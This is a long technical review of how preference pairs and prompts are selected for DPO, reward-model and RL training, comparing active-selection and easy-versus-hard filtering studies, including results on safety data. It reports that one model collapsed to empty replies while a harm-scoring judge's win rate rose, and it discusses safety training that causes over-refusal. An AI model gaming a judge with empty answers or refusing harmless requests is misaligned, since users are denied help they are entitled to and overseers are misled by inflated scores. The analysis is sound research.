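### Ten thousand labels in online DPO

Oh and colleagues tested the two-step version in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the candidate answers. A judge supplied the labels, and the active and random runs differed only in the selection step. Each run took 625 steps of 64 pairs and used each pair for four updates, which implies about 10,000 labels.

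The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The models had up to 7 billion parameters. The judges included DeBERTa, an older reward model that the team chose because it was weak; Beaver, a reward model built for safety; Skywork, a strong general reward model; and three sizes of GPT-5. The team ran each combination with three seeds. It measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

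Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, judge and model. On harmlessness alone, each method led in six of twelve combinations. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random sampling led for all three models, and its win rate for Qwen3-1.7B was 85%, compared with 66% for the selection rule. Benchmark accuracy rose slightly more under the rule in those runs. One cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 181 seconds on an H200 GPU with the rule and 9 seconds with random sampling.

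The result that most favors the rule comes from Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with the Beaver judge. Benchmark accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points under random sampling and by +0.06 ± 0.36 under the rule (mean ± standard deviation across seeds). The large spread under random sampling suggests that one run collapsed. Two runs that lost 0.4 points each and a third that lost 28 would give almost exactly that mean and standard deviation.

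Oh and colleagues suggest that the rule may stabilise training in fragile settings, but three seeds are weak evidence for this. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing regardless of the selection method, all three runs under the rule would avoid collapse 30% of the time. With the DeBERTa judge, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B both showed the same pattern on harmlessness, which makes chance a less likely explanation there. But on UltraFeedback, three combinations lost more than 9 points on average under random sampling, and three did under the rule.

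A model can collapse while its win rate rises. Oh and colleagues tracked 16 answers from Gemma-2B during training with the Beaver judge. By step 300, 15 were empty, and from step 500 all were, yet the win rate rose above 70%. An empty reply to the question about the neighbour's dog contains no poisoning advice, so a judge that scores harm may well rate it above a real answer.

Two other rules also did worse than random sampling on safety data. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ActiveDPO, the gradient-based rule from Lin and colleagues, and APO, the rule from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Every method received 1,800 labels on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with each label covering either helpfulness or harmlessness. Random sampling achieved a higher average reward and win rate than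 both rules on all three models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the win rates were 66% for random sampling, 55% for APO and 41% for ActiveDPO, and both active rules improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness.

Vu and colleagues' own rule did beat random sampling, with a win rate of 70% on the same model. It chooses both the pair and the question for the labeller, favouring cases where the label is expected to contradict the model's current preference. However, they report variation only across repeated evaluations, and a second training run might have changed the ranking.

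### Answers from thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* used a much more varied pool. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 61,000 prompts. That makes 435 possible pairs per prompt, and the method selects one of them.

To predict the quality of each answer, the ETH Zurich team trained 20 small networks on embeddings from an existing reward model and updated them after every 64 prompts. The average of the 20 predictions is the estimated reward $r$, and their standard deviation $s$ measures the uncertainty. Each answer has a lower bound $r - cs$ and an upper bound $r + cs$, where $c$ is 1 or 2.

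The team proposed two rules that look for large quality gaps:

- **Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS)** draws a random score for every answer, uniformly between its bounds, and takes the answer with the highest score. It then draws new scores and takes the answer with the lowest.
- **DeltaUCB** uses no randomness. It takes the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the upper bound of one answer minus the lower bound of the other:

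$$\max_{j\neq k}\ \big[(r_j + c\,s_j) - (r_k - c\,s_k)\big]$$

Suppose the pool contains four answers to the question about the dog. A considerate refusal has bounds of 1.5 and 2.5, a curt refusal 0.5 and 1.5, a poisoning recipe −1.5 and −0.5, and a garbled answer −2 and 1. Neither DeltaUCB nor DRTS would compare the two refusals. DeltaUCB pairs the considerate refusal with the garbled answer, because their optimistic gap is $2.5-(-2)=4.5$, while the gap to the recipe is only 4. DRTS always picks the considerate refusal as the best answer. For the worst answer, it picks the recipe two-thirds of the time and the garbled answer otherwise.

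A large Qwen model judged the answers by scoring them for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won the comparison. The team then used each method's comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains over the scores before this training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general requests.

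| Method | Pair it selects | Answers to judge per prompt | Gain after DPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any two answers | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback heuristic | Best of four random answers, and one of the other three | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model's answers, assuming the large one wins | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
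| InfoMax | Pair with the most uncertain preference | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two answers likely to be good | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its toughest rival | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | Likely best and likely worst | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest optimistic gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Rules designed to pick two good answers did worse than random sampling. Double Thompson Sampling chose pairs whose preferred and rejected answers averaged 4.9 and 4.6 out of 5, which left little difference to learn from. The averages for DRTS were 4.8 and 2.0.

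With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 labels chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 labels chosen at random. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection, a saving of about a third.

The reward-model advantage in the table nearly disappeared when the team repeated selection with five seeds. The average gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, practically the same as the single run of random sampling. The DPO gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101. Tuning may explain part of the drop. The team tried 12 settings for each active rule and kept the ones that scored best on the final benchmarks, while random sampling had no such settings to tune. The advantage also shrank with SimPO, an alternative to DPO. Random sampling gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181, a difference about as large as the spread between seeds.

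### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues and the ETH Zurich team both tested rules that favor large quality gaps, so a preference for clear pairs can't by itself explain the disagreement. The variety of the pool probably explains much of it. When the ETH Zurich team kept only the 15 largest models, the DPO gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, it was 0.090. In online DPO, every answer to a prompt comes from the same model, so the answers are likely to be much closer in quality and the pool may contain few large gaps to select.

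The source of the answers also limits what a model can learn from a label. Many preferred answers in *ActiveUltraFeedback* came from models far larger than the one in training, so that model could learn from answers it would rarely write itself. In online training, the model can already produce every preferred answer. Oh and colleagues think that such answers are informative enough for random sampling to work well, and that a capable model needs little steering.

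The two methods also estimate the gap differently. The implicit reward learns only from the labels bought so far, while the networks in *ActiveUltraFeedback* used embeddings from Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already learned from a large set of earlier comparisons. The count of 5,000 to 10,000 labels excludes those comparisons. A developer working on a type of harm that existing reward models handle poorly would start with worse estimates and might save fewer labels.

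With DPO, more than half of DRTS's average advantage over random sampling comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to general requests. None of the four benchmarks measures harmful answers or over-refusal, and the judge didn't score harmlessness, so the savings may not carry over to safety training.

Random sampling has been a strong baseline in other fields too. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019) found that active learning methods for image classification often failed to beat it, especially with small budgets. The proposed explanation is that the selected examples no longer represent the whole dataset, which hurts more than their extra information helps. Score-based filtering can have a similar problem when a developer keeps very little data.

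### When the extra computing pays for itself

Let $p$ be the price of a label, $e$ the extra computing cost per label under the active rule, and $f$ the fraction of labels that the rule saves at equal performance. If random sampling needs $n$ labels, it costs $np$, while the rule costs $(1-f)\,n\,(p+e)$. The rule is cheaper when

$$f > \frac{e}{p+e}$$

In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, the rule added 172 seconds to each cycle, or 2.7 seconds per label for a batch of 64 pairs. At an assumed GPU price of \$4 an hour, $e$ is about 0.3 cents per label.

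In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the judge took about 600 GPU-hours to score 1.8 million answers. That is 2.4 GPU-seconds per pair, so an AI label costs about 0.26 cents at the same assumed price. For human labels, the table uses the Skywork estimates of \$0.10 to \$0.70.

| Source of label | Price per label | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | \$0.0026 | 53% |
| Person, lower estimate | \$0.10 | 2.9% |
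| Person, upper estimate | \$0.70 | 0.4% |

With human labels, the rule would have to save only about 3% of them to break even despite the twentyfold slowdown, but Oh and colleagues found no consistent saving. The 3% figure is also uncertain because their timing table reports seconds per query, and a query could mean a batch or a single pair. If it means a single pair, the extra cost is 19 cents per label, and the break-even saving for human labels rises to between 21% and 66%.

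For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, most of the extra cost comes from generating 30 answers per prompt. Collecting 10,000 comparisons with DRTS takes about 104 GPU-hours for generation and selection. Collecting 60,000 random comparisons takes about 40 GPU-hours, because each needs only two answers. The additional 64 hours cost about \$260 at the assumed price and replace 50,000 labels, so DRTS saves money if a label costs more than about half a cent. It therefore saves money with human labels, which cost at least 19 times that threshold, but not with the AI judge's labels, which cost half of it.

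This calculation assumes that random sampling needed all 60,000 labels. If its performance had levelled off after 20,000, DRTS would replace only 10,000 labels and the break-even price would be 3.6 cents, still well below the price of a human label.

### What a fair test requires

Every method should receive the same number of labels, including those used for warm-up and tuning. Vu and colleagues counted the 300 random labels from their rule's first round toward its normal budget. MaxMin, by contrast, looks efficient only if one ignores the 30 answers the judge must score for each prompt. The methods should also choose from the same candidates, or at least generate them in the same way.

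The labels a rule starts with also affect its results. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) recommends testing each rule with small, medium and large starting budgets, because some rules fail when they start with few labels. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that researchers often choose the first labelled set to have a known balance of classes. A developer with an unlabelled pool can't do this, because nobody knows yet how many of the prompts involve self-harm or weapons.

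A test also needs several training seeds for both random sampling and the active rule. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites differences of up to 13% between published results for random sampling on the same dataset and settings. If win rates have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the test could easily miss a true gain of 3 points. Nine seeds per method reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

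Researchers should publish performance at many label counts, because a single figure for labels saved can mislead. According to the biodiversity paper, such a figure depends on the assumption that both methods eventually reach the same performance. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, random sampling ended at 0.046 after DPO and DRTS at 0.127, so the result is better evidence that DRTS gives higher quality than that it needs exactly one-sixth as many labels.

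The evaluator should be separate from the judge that supplied the training labels. Oh and colleagues used GPT-5 models in both roles, and Vu and colleagues used the same reward models to label pairs and measure average reward, but added GPT-4o as a second evaluator. At least some of the labels should come from people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks. When crowdworkers supplied the labels, no method did better with active selection than with random sampling, possibly because the workers' preferences differed in ways that the models couldn't represent.

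For safety training, the test has to measure harmful answers, over-refusal and general ability together. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten training examples, all of them harmful requests, were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests. The model then also refused many harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. A selection rule that favours harmful prompts could produce the same effect and still look very efficient if the test counted only harmful answers. Such a test would also give a perfect score to the Gemma model that returned only empty replies.

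## Easy and hard pairs in reward models and direct preference optimization

Some selection rules favor near-ties, and others favor pairs with a large quality gap. Several teams have tested these approaches more directly by sorting the comparisons in already labeled datasets by difficulty and training on only the easiest or the hardest. Their conclusions conflict. One team more than doubled a model's win rate by discarding the hardest half of a dataset, while another did better with only the hardest tenth than with a random tenth.

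### Measures of difficulty

These studies use five measures of difficulty, which differ in where the scores come from and in whether the developer needs the label.

| Measure | Calculation | Does it need the pair's label? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle reward gap | Score difference under a reward model that the researchers treat as correct | No, because the oracle's scores already imply a preference |
| Judge-score margin | Difference between a judge's ratings of the two responses | No human label, but the judge has to rate both responses |
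| Implicit reward gap | Difference between the two implicit rewards in DPO | Only for the sign, not for the size |
| Validation loss | DPO loss under a model that did not train on the pair | Yes |
| Learned step | Training step after which the model reliably favours the preferred response | Yes |

The last three are closely related. Write $g = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ for the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This gap is negative when the model sides with the rejected response. The validation loss is then

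$$\text{VL} = -\log\sigma(g) = \log\left(1+e^{-g}\right)$$

which falls steadily as $g$ rises. For any single model, the two measures therefore put comparisons in the same order.

The learned step is based on the same gap, tracked during training. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) counted a comparison as learned once $g$ stayed above 0.4, which means the model gives the preferred response about a 60% chance of being the better one. They followed 300 held-out comparisons through 40 training runs with four models, and the models learned them in a similar order each time. For each model, a comparison's average learned step correlated with its average validation loss at 0.92 to 0.93. They then used the loss instead, because finding the learned step requires checking the model after every update.

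A pair can be easy according to judge scores but very hard according to a model's implicit rewards. In the question about the neighbour's dog, response A refuses and explains noise complaints, while response B gives a poisoning recipe. A safety judge might rate A at 5 and B at 1, the widest margin on a five-point scale, so the pair is easy. If a model has learned mainly to follow instructions, its implicit rewards might be −1 for A and +2 for B. The gap $g$ would then be −3 and the validation loss 3.05, compared with 0.69 for a tie, so the same pair would be very hard.

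Real datasets also show this disagreement. Gao and colleagues sorted comparisons into three levels of validation loss and found that score margins from a reward model and from GPT-4 overlapped heavily across the levels. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that implicit reward gaps correlated only weakly with the gaps from a separate reward model, but that implicit gaps from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other.

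### The case for easy pairs

Gao and colleagues built a filtering method, Selective DPO, on validation loss:

1. Split the labelled dataset into two random halves and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Repeat this with two more random splits, which gives six reference models in total.
3. Average each comparison's loss over the three reference models that did not train on it.
4. Keep the comparisons with the lowest average loss and train the final model on them, from easiest to hardest.

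The main experiment kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On the 805 requests of AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B beat GPT-4-Turbo 28.9% of the time after Selective DPO and 12.5% after ordinary DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 25.3% and 15.5%. These are gains of 16.4 and 9.8 points, but part of the improvement comes from longer answers, which the judge tends to prefer. With the benchmark's correction for length, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points. The team chose the 50% cut-off after seeing how models scored on the same AlpacaEval questions, so the gains on new prompts may be smaller.

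Shuffled easy comparisons worked about as well as sorted ones, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard comparisons rather than from the order of training. Gao and colleagues think the hard comparisons require distinctions that the model lacks the capacity to learn. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of a dataset of 7,000 comparisons, starting with the easiest. They then fitted a curve to the scores to estimate the best share, which was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

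They also considered whether hard comparisons have wrong labels. Performance still dropped when they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But flipping only helps if most of those labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping every label would make 70% wrong. The test therefore doesn't rule out a lot of noise, and the paper's own examples contain some. In one of the three hardest comparisons it prints, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase, and the "preferred" response adds a long travel guide.

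In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate difficulty from such problems by assuming access to an oracle reward model. Easier pairs gave better results in reward modelling, in DPO and in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning on sampled answers. The advantage was larger for smaller base models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. This is not a saving in labelling, because a developer who had an oracle could use it to label the whole pool.

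#### Two arguments from noise

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, a different group from the one behind ActiveDPO, offer a mathematical reason to prefer large gaps. Suppose a share $p$ of labellers would prefer response A, and the reward model scores A above B by $g$. If the developer buys one label and it favours A, the training loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$. Averaged over all the labellers, the loss would be $-p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$. The difference between the two is

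$$(1-p)\,g$$

The paper squares this error and averages it over the dataset. It then treats that average as the product of an average for $p$ and an average for $g$, and concludes that the error is smallest when $p$ is high and varies little between pairs. This step is doubtful because $p$ and $g$ move together, with $p = \sigma(g)$ under the Bradley-Terry model. The error is then 0.09 at a gap of 0.2, peaks at 0.28 near a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a gap of 3. Near-ties also have a small error because the loss is almost the same whichever response wins. The argument is therefore a stronger case against middling gaps than against very small ones.

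Their data are more persuasive. They asked GPT-4 to judge each of 512 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data 12 times. In the fifth with the largest reward gaps, GPT-4 was unanimous on more than half of the pairs and agreed with the original label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40% of the pairs and agreed with the original label less than 50% of the time. Buying more labels for each pair is an expensive remedy, because estimating $p$ to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes up to 97 labels.

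Deng and colleagues start from a different effect of noise, which is that wrong labels make a reward model underestimate the gap in reward between two responses. If the true gap is 3, a careful labeller prefers the better response 95% of the time. If a random 20% of labels are reversed, the observed rate falls to 77%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.2. Training on comparisons with large estimated gaps raises the estimates again but can raise them too far, so the paper recommends regularisation or early stopping.

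Because any single estimate of the gap can be wrong, their method, BeeS, combines an implicit reward gap with the gap from an outside reward model. It converts each gap to a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is right, and combines the two probabilities as follows:

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A comparison with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 gets a combined score of 0.84, while one with 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.69. BeeS therefore ranks a comparison with moderate support from both sources above one with strong support from one source and little from the other.

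The experiments also separate hard comparisons into near-ties, where the gap is close to zero, and negative-gap comparisons, where the scoring model gives a clearly higher score to the response that the labeller rejected. The table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO on 2,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons used for training | Anthropic data | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
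|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.3% | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| Outside reward model, most positive gaps | 82.3% | 91.2% | 66.3% |
| Outside reward model, near-ties | 76.5% | 73.3% | 42.0% |
| Outside reward model, most negative gaps | 69.8% | 25.8% | 22.0% |
| Implicit reward, most positive gaps | 92.3% | 89.8% | 30.8% |
| Implicit reward, near-ties | 81.3% | 77.1% | 43.0% |
| Implicit reward, most negative gaps | 32.0% | 37.0% | 19.8% |
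| BeeS | 90.3% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Full dataset | 92.0% | 81.0% | 36.8% |

Near-ties did somewhat worse than random sampling on all three datasets, and comparisons with negative gaps did far worse. But easy comparisons were not always better than random ones. On the summaries, comparisons with the most positive implicit gaps did much worse than random sampling, and on Anthropic's data, the comparisons that the outside reward model rated as easy did no better than random ones. That reward model ranked highly on standard tests, so a good general score does not guarantee useful estimates of difficulty on safety data.

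Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, used Anthropic's prompts and called a pair easy if a reward model scored its two responses more than 2 points apart. DPO on 20,000 easy pairs earned an average reward of 1.907, against 1.859 for all 80,000 pairs. The difference favours easy pairs but is small, and the reward model that had selected those pairs also graded the results. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the full set of prompts gave the best result.

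### The case for hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for hard pairs from the size of the training update. For one comparison, the size of the DPO gradient is

$$\sigma(-g)\,\left\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right\|$$

The first factor is 0.5 at a gap of zero and about 0.05 at a gap of 3. If the second factor is the same for both comparisons, the one with a gap of zero changes the model about ten times as much as the one with a gap of 3.

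Using this argument to justify the method has three problems. First, the argument assumes that no gap is negative, because a negative gap raises the first factor above 0.5. But the method ranks comparisons from the lowest signed gap upwards, so it selects negative gaps first. If those labels are wrong, the updates are large and point in the wrong direction. Second, the argument ignores the second factor, which is close to zero when the two responses are nearly identical. Third, the gaps come from a different model that has already had preference training, whereas every gap is still zero in the model about to start DPO.

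The method beat random selection in experiments by Qi and colleagues, who trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO on the hardest 10% of each of four datasets. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, the reward models were 1.3 to 4.0 points more accurate than those trained on a random 10% of the same data, but less accurate than those trained on the full dataset in three of the four cases. For Skywork's preference data, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61% with the hard subset and 84% with the full dataset.

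With DPO, the hard subset had a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate than the full dataset on all four datasets. A random 10% also beat the full dataset on three of them, so much of that advantage comes from using less data in this particular training setup. The hard subset beat random selection by 0.8 to 2.0 points, which is a more informative comparison.

Qi and colleagues report that their method also beat the one from Gao and colleagues, Selective DPO. However, they describe that baseline as selecting comparisons with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Selective DPO selects them by validation loss. They also gave every method only 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues used half and found that keeping too few comparisons hurts. The result is therefore weak evidence about Selective DPO as originally designed.

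#### A different use for near-ties

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, suggest that near-ties cause trouble because of how DPO uses them. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by judge-score margin and trained on 5,000 comparisons from each. Performance fell steadily from the easy group to the hard one. One likely cause is that DPO rewards only the difference between the two responses' probabilities, so it can lower both.

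Suppose two refusals share most of their wording, and $\beta$ is 0.1. An update lowers the log-probability of the preferred refusal by 10 and that of the rejected one by 15. The implicit rewards are then −1.0 and −1.5, so the gap between them has grown from zero to 0.5 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. But the model is now less likely to give either refusal, and the loss does not prevent the lost probability from going to harmful answers.

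MixDPO trains with DPO on the easy comparisons first, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the hard ones, which teaches the model to imitate the preferred response and does not use the rejected one. On UltraFeedback, it treats the 7,387 comparisons with a margin below 0.5 as hard. MixDPO did better than ordinary DPO and several variants on three general benchmarks, with the largest gains on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2.

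This shows that a response from a near-tie can be good training material, but it is weak evidence that the label is worth buying. When two responses are about equally good, imitating either one may help equally. Repeating the last stage with the rejected responses could show whether the label adds anything.

### A rejected answer that is bad but not the worst

Both camps usually compare one end of a scale with the other. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the points in between. They generated 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked answers at seven positions: the best, the worst, the mean $\mu$, and one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of the mean. (Here $\sigma$ is a spread of scores, not the logistic function.) For each of four starting models, they trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible kinds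 of pair.

The table shows the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates when the preferred answer was always the best of the 200.

| Rejected answer | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
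| $\mu$ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

The smallest gap gave the worst result for every model, but the largest gap was never the best. Training loss was lowest with the worst-of-200 pairs, which made the team suspect overfitting. A similar problem seems likely in safety training. If the worst answer about the dog is gibberish, a model can learn to avoid gibberish without learning anything about poison.

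The paper's practical recipe prefers the best of all the answers but rejects the worst of only five random ones, which avoids always using the lowest-scoring answer. If scores follow a normal curve, the worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Easy pairs are therefore not always better, even in studies of general helpfulness, because a rule that always maximises the gap can choose pairs with a larger gap than is most useful.

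### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict arises because studies measure difficulty differently. A study that removes near-ties under a judge may remove different comparisons from one that removes those with high validation loss. But this cannot reconcile Gao and colleagues with Qi and colleagues. Validation loss and the signed implicit gap rank comparisons in the same order for any one model, so Gao and colleagues discard comparisons from the end of the ranking where Qi and colleagues look for training data.

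The two teams used different models to calculate the gaps. Gao and colleagues trained their reference models on the dataset itself, so a comparison is hard if it departs from the preferences in the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other preference data. That difference may matter, but when Qi and colleagues replaced their model with models from two other families, the resulting reward models performed about as well.

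Deng and colleagues found that both near-ties and pairs with negative implicit gaps did worse than random sampling on UltraFeedback, yet Qi and colleagues got an improvement by selecting the lowest gaps in the same dataset. The results conflict whether Qi and colleagues selected mainly near-ties or mainly negative gaps. The studies differed in the size and earlier training of their starting models and in the number of comparisons. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. The number of comparisons could matter because the best choice of pairs can change with the budget.

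Model capacity accounts for another part. The evidence includes the trend from 64% to 81% in Gao and colleagues' experiments and the stronger effect that Wibisono and colleagues found in small models. Deng and colleagues also trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the 10% of comparisons that BeeS ranked highest. With the length correction, training on this subset beat training on the full dataset by 6.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. If that pattern continues, filtering out hard comparisons may bring little benefit to much larger models.

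Capacity alone doesn't explain every result. The reward model that Qi and colleagues trained successfully on hard comparisons had only 2 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues observed that training loss fell as quickly on comparisons with negative gaps as on those with positive ones, but learning the negative-gap comparisons made the model's answers worse. Only the near-ties were slow to learn, as one would expect if capacity were limited or the labels were close to random.

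Noise therefore seems to explain the damage from negative gaps better than capacity does, but capacity may matter more for comparisons that require skill. In the medium-difficulty comparisons that Gao and colleagues inspected, the labels looked correct, but the tasks involved long calculations or translation between Japanese and Filipino. Easy pairs had an advantage in the oracle experiments, which also suggests that bad labels aren't the only cause.

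The loss function also matters, because a near-tie that destabilises DPO can still be useful for imitation. In Gou and Nguyen's experiment, PPO did best with all the prompts. PPO uses only the prompt from a hard pair and samples new answers to it, so it avoids training on the original near-tie. But the loss function can't fully explain whether easy or hard pairs work better, because Wibisono and colleagues found the same advantage for easy pairs across three training methods, while Qi and colleagues found an advantage for hard pairs with both DPO and reward models.

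Shared evaluators, which made the ActiveDPO results hard to interpret, can also exaggerate the advantage of easy pairs. This is a serious concern for the 2024 result, but less so for BeeS and *Finding the Sweet Spot*, where reward models helped choose the comparisons and GPT-4 or the AlpacaEval judge graded the answers. Gao and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM to grade their analysis of model size, but ArmoRM didn't calculate the validation losses, and other judges graded the main comparison with DPO. The advantage of easy pairs in general helpfulness therefore doesn't depend on shared evaluators.

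### Estimating difficulty before buying labels

Selective DPO, as Gao and colleagues tested it, cannot reduce labelling costs because it needs the label of every comparison to calculate the losses. It also trains six extra models before discarding half of the data. BeeS needs labels too, because it ranks comparisons by signed gaps. Without labels, a developer knows only the size of a gap, and Deng and colleagues found that large positive and large negative gaps have opposite effects.

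The agreement rates from Lin and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how many labels a developer must buy for each usable comparison, if the developer keeps only the pairs on which GPT-4 agrees. The developer must buy about 1.2 labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, where agreement was 83%, and more than two in the fifth with the smallest gaps, where agreement was below 50%. Pairs with large gaps look like much better value by this calculation.

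But the calculation counts every disagreement as a labelling error, when the model may be the one that is wrong, as with the poisoning recipe. Filtering experiments can't show how often this happens in a new pool. Negative gaps may come mostly from labelling mistakes in an old crowdsourced dataset, while in a new expert-labelled one they may reveal the model's mistakes. A developer could check by having a second expert label a small random sample of the pairs with negative gaps before deciding whether to discard the rest.

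### Results on safety data

Most of the evidence is about general helpfulness. The main results for Selective DPO, MixDPO and *Finding the Sweet Spot* come from general chat benchmarks, and Wibisono and colleagues report no separate safety result with their main findings.

The clearest result specific to safety favours hard comparisons. RewardBench has a safety section, and Qi and colleagues report accuracy on it for each reward model:

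| Training data | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, human preferences | 80.6% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Skywork | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| RLHFlow | 82.2% | 79.1% | 80.8% |

The hard subset was ahead on all four datasets, including those where it scored below the full dataset overall. This may be because clear pairs mostly repeat distinctions the model already makes, such as between a refusal and an obviously harmful answer, while hard pairs contain more borderline cases. The test measures whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, and a language model trained with that reward model could still behave differently. Qi and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's data, where the hard 10% reached 70.5% on RewardBench overall, against 68.0% for a random 10% and 71.1% for the full set. They give no separate safety figure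 for that experiment.

By contrast, easy pairs did better in studies that used Anthropic's data and evaluated a language model's answers. Deng and colleagues report a win rate of 92% with the easiest comparisons by implicit gap and 84% with random ones. Lin and colleagues also report better alignment after filtering for large gaps, on a test set of 700 helpfulness prompts and 300 harmlessness prompts. Both evaluations combine helpfulness with harmlessness, so a model could score higher by answering ordinary questions better without becoming safer. In a similar result from Gou and Nguyen, human judges preferred the two-stage method, which uses DPO on easy pairs and then PPO on hard prompts, to PPO alone on 62% of helpful prompts. On harmless prompts, they called 78% of the comparisons a tie.

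Removing hard comparisons can also disproportionately remove examples from one subject. After Selective DPO on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to a formatting problem and partly to the loss of mathematical examples, which tend to be hard. Keeping another 10% of the data raised the score to 28.6%.

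A safety dataset could lose its borderline questions in the same way. A dog owner who asks which household substances are poisonous needs an answer, even though the question resembles the one about the neighbour's dog. If comparisons like this have a high validation loss, the filter removes them and leaves mostly obvious refusals. A developer can guard against this by setting a separate cut-off for each type of request and testing for over-refusal before and after filtering.

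## Hard prompts in reinforcement learning on sampled answers

Each comparison in those experiments contains two fixed responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so the developer chooses prompts instead of pairs. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) concluded that a developer who has the budget to label only a tenth of a mathematics dataset should choose the hardest tenth. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that including the hardest quarter of a general dataset made the model slightly worse.

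### Learning from a group of answers

Pikus and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, training proceeds as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ answers.
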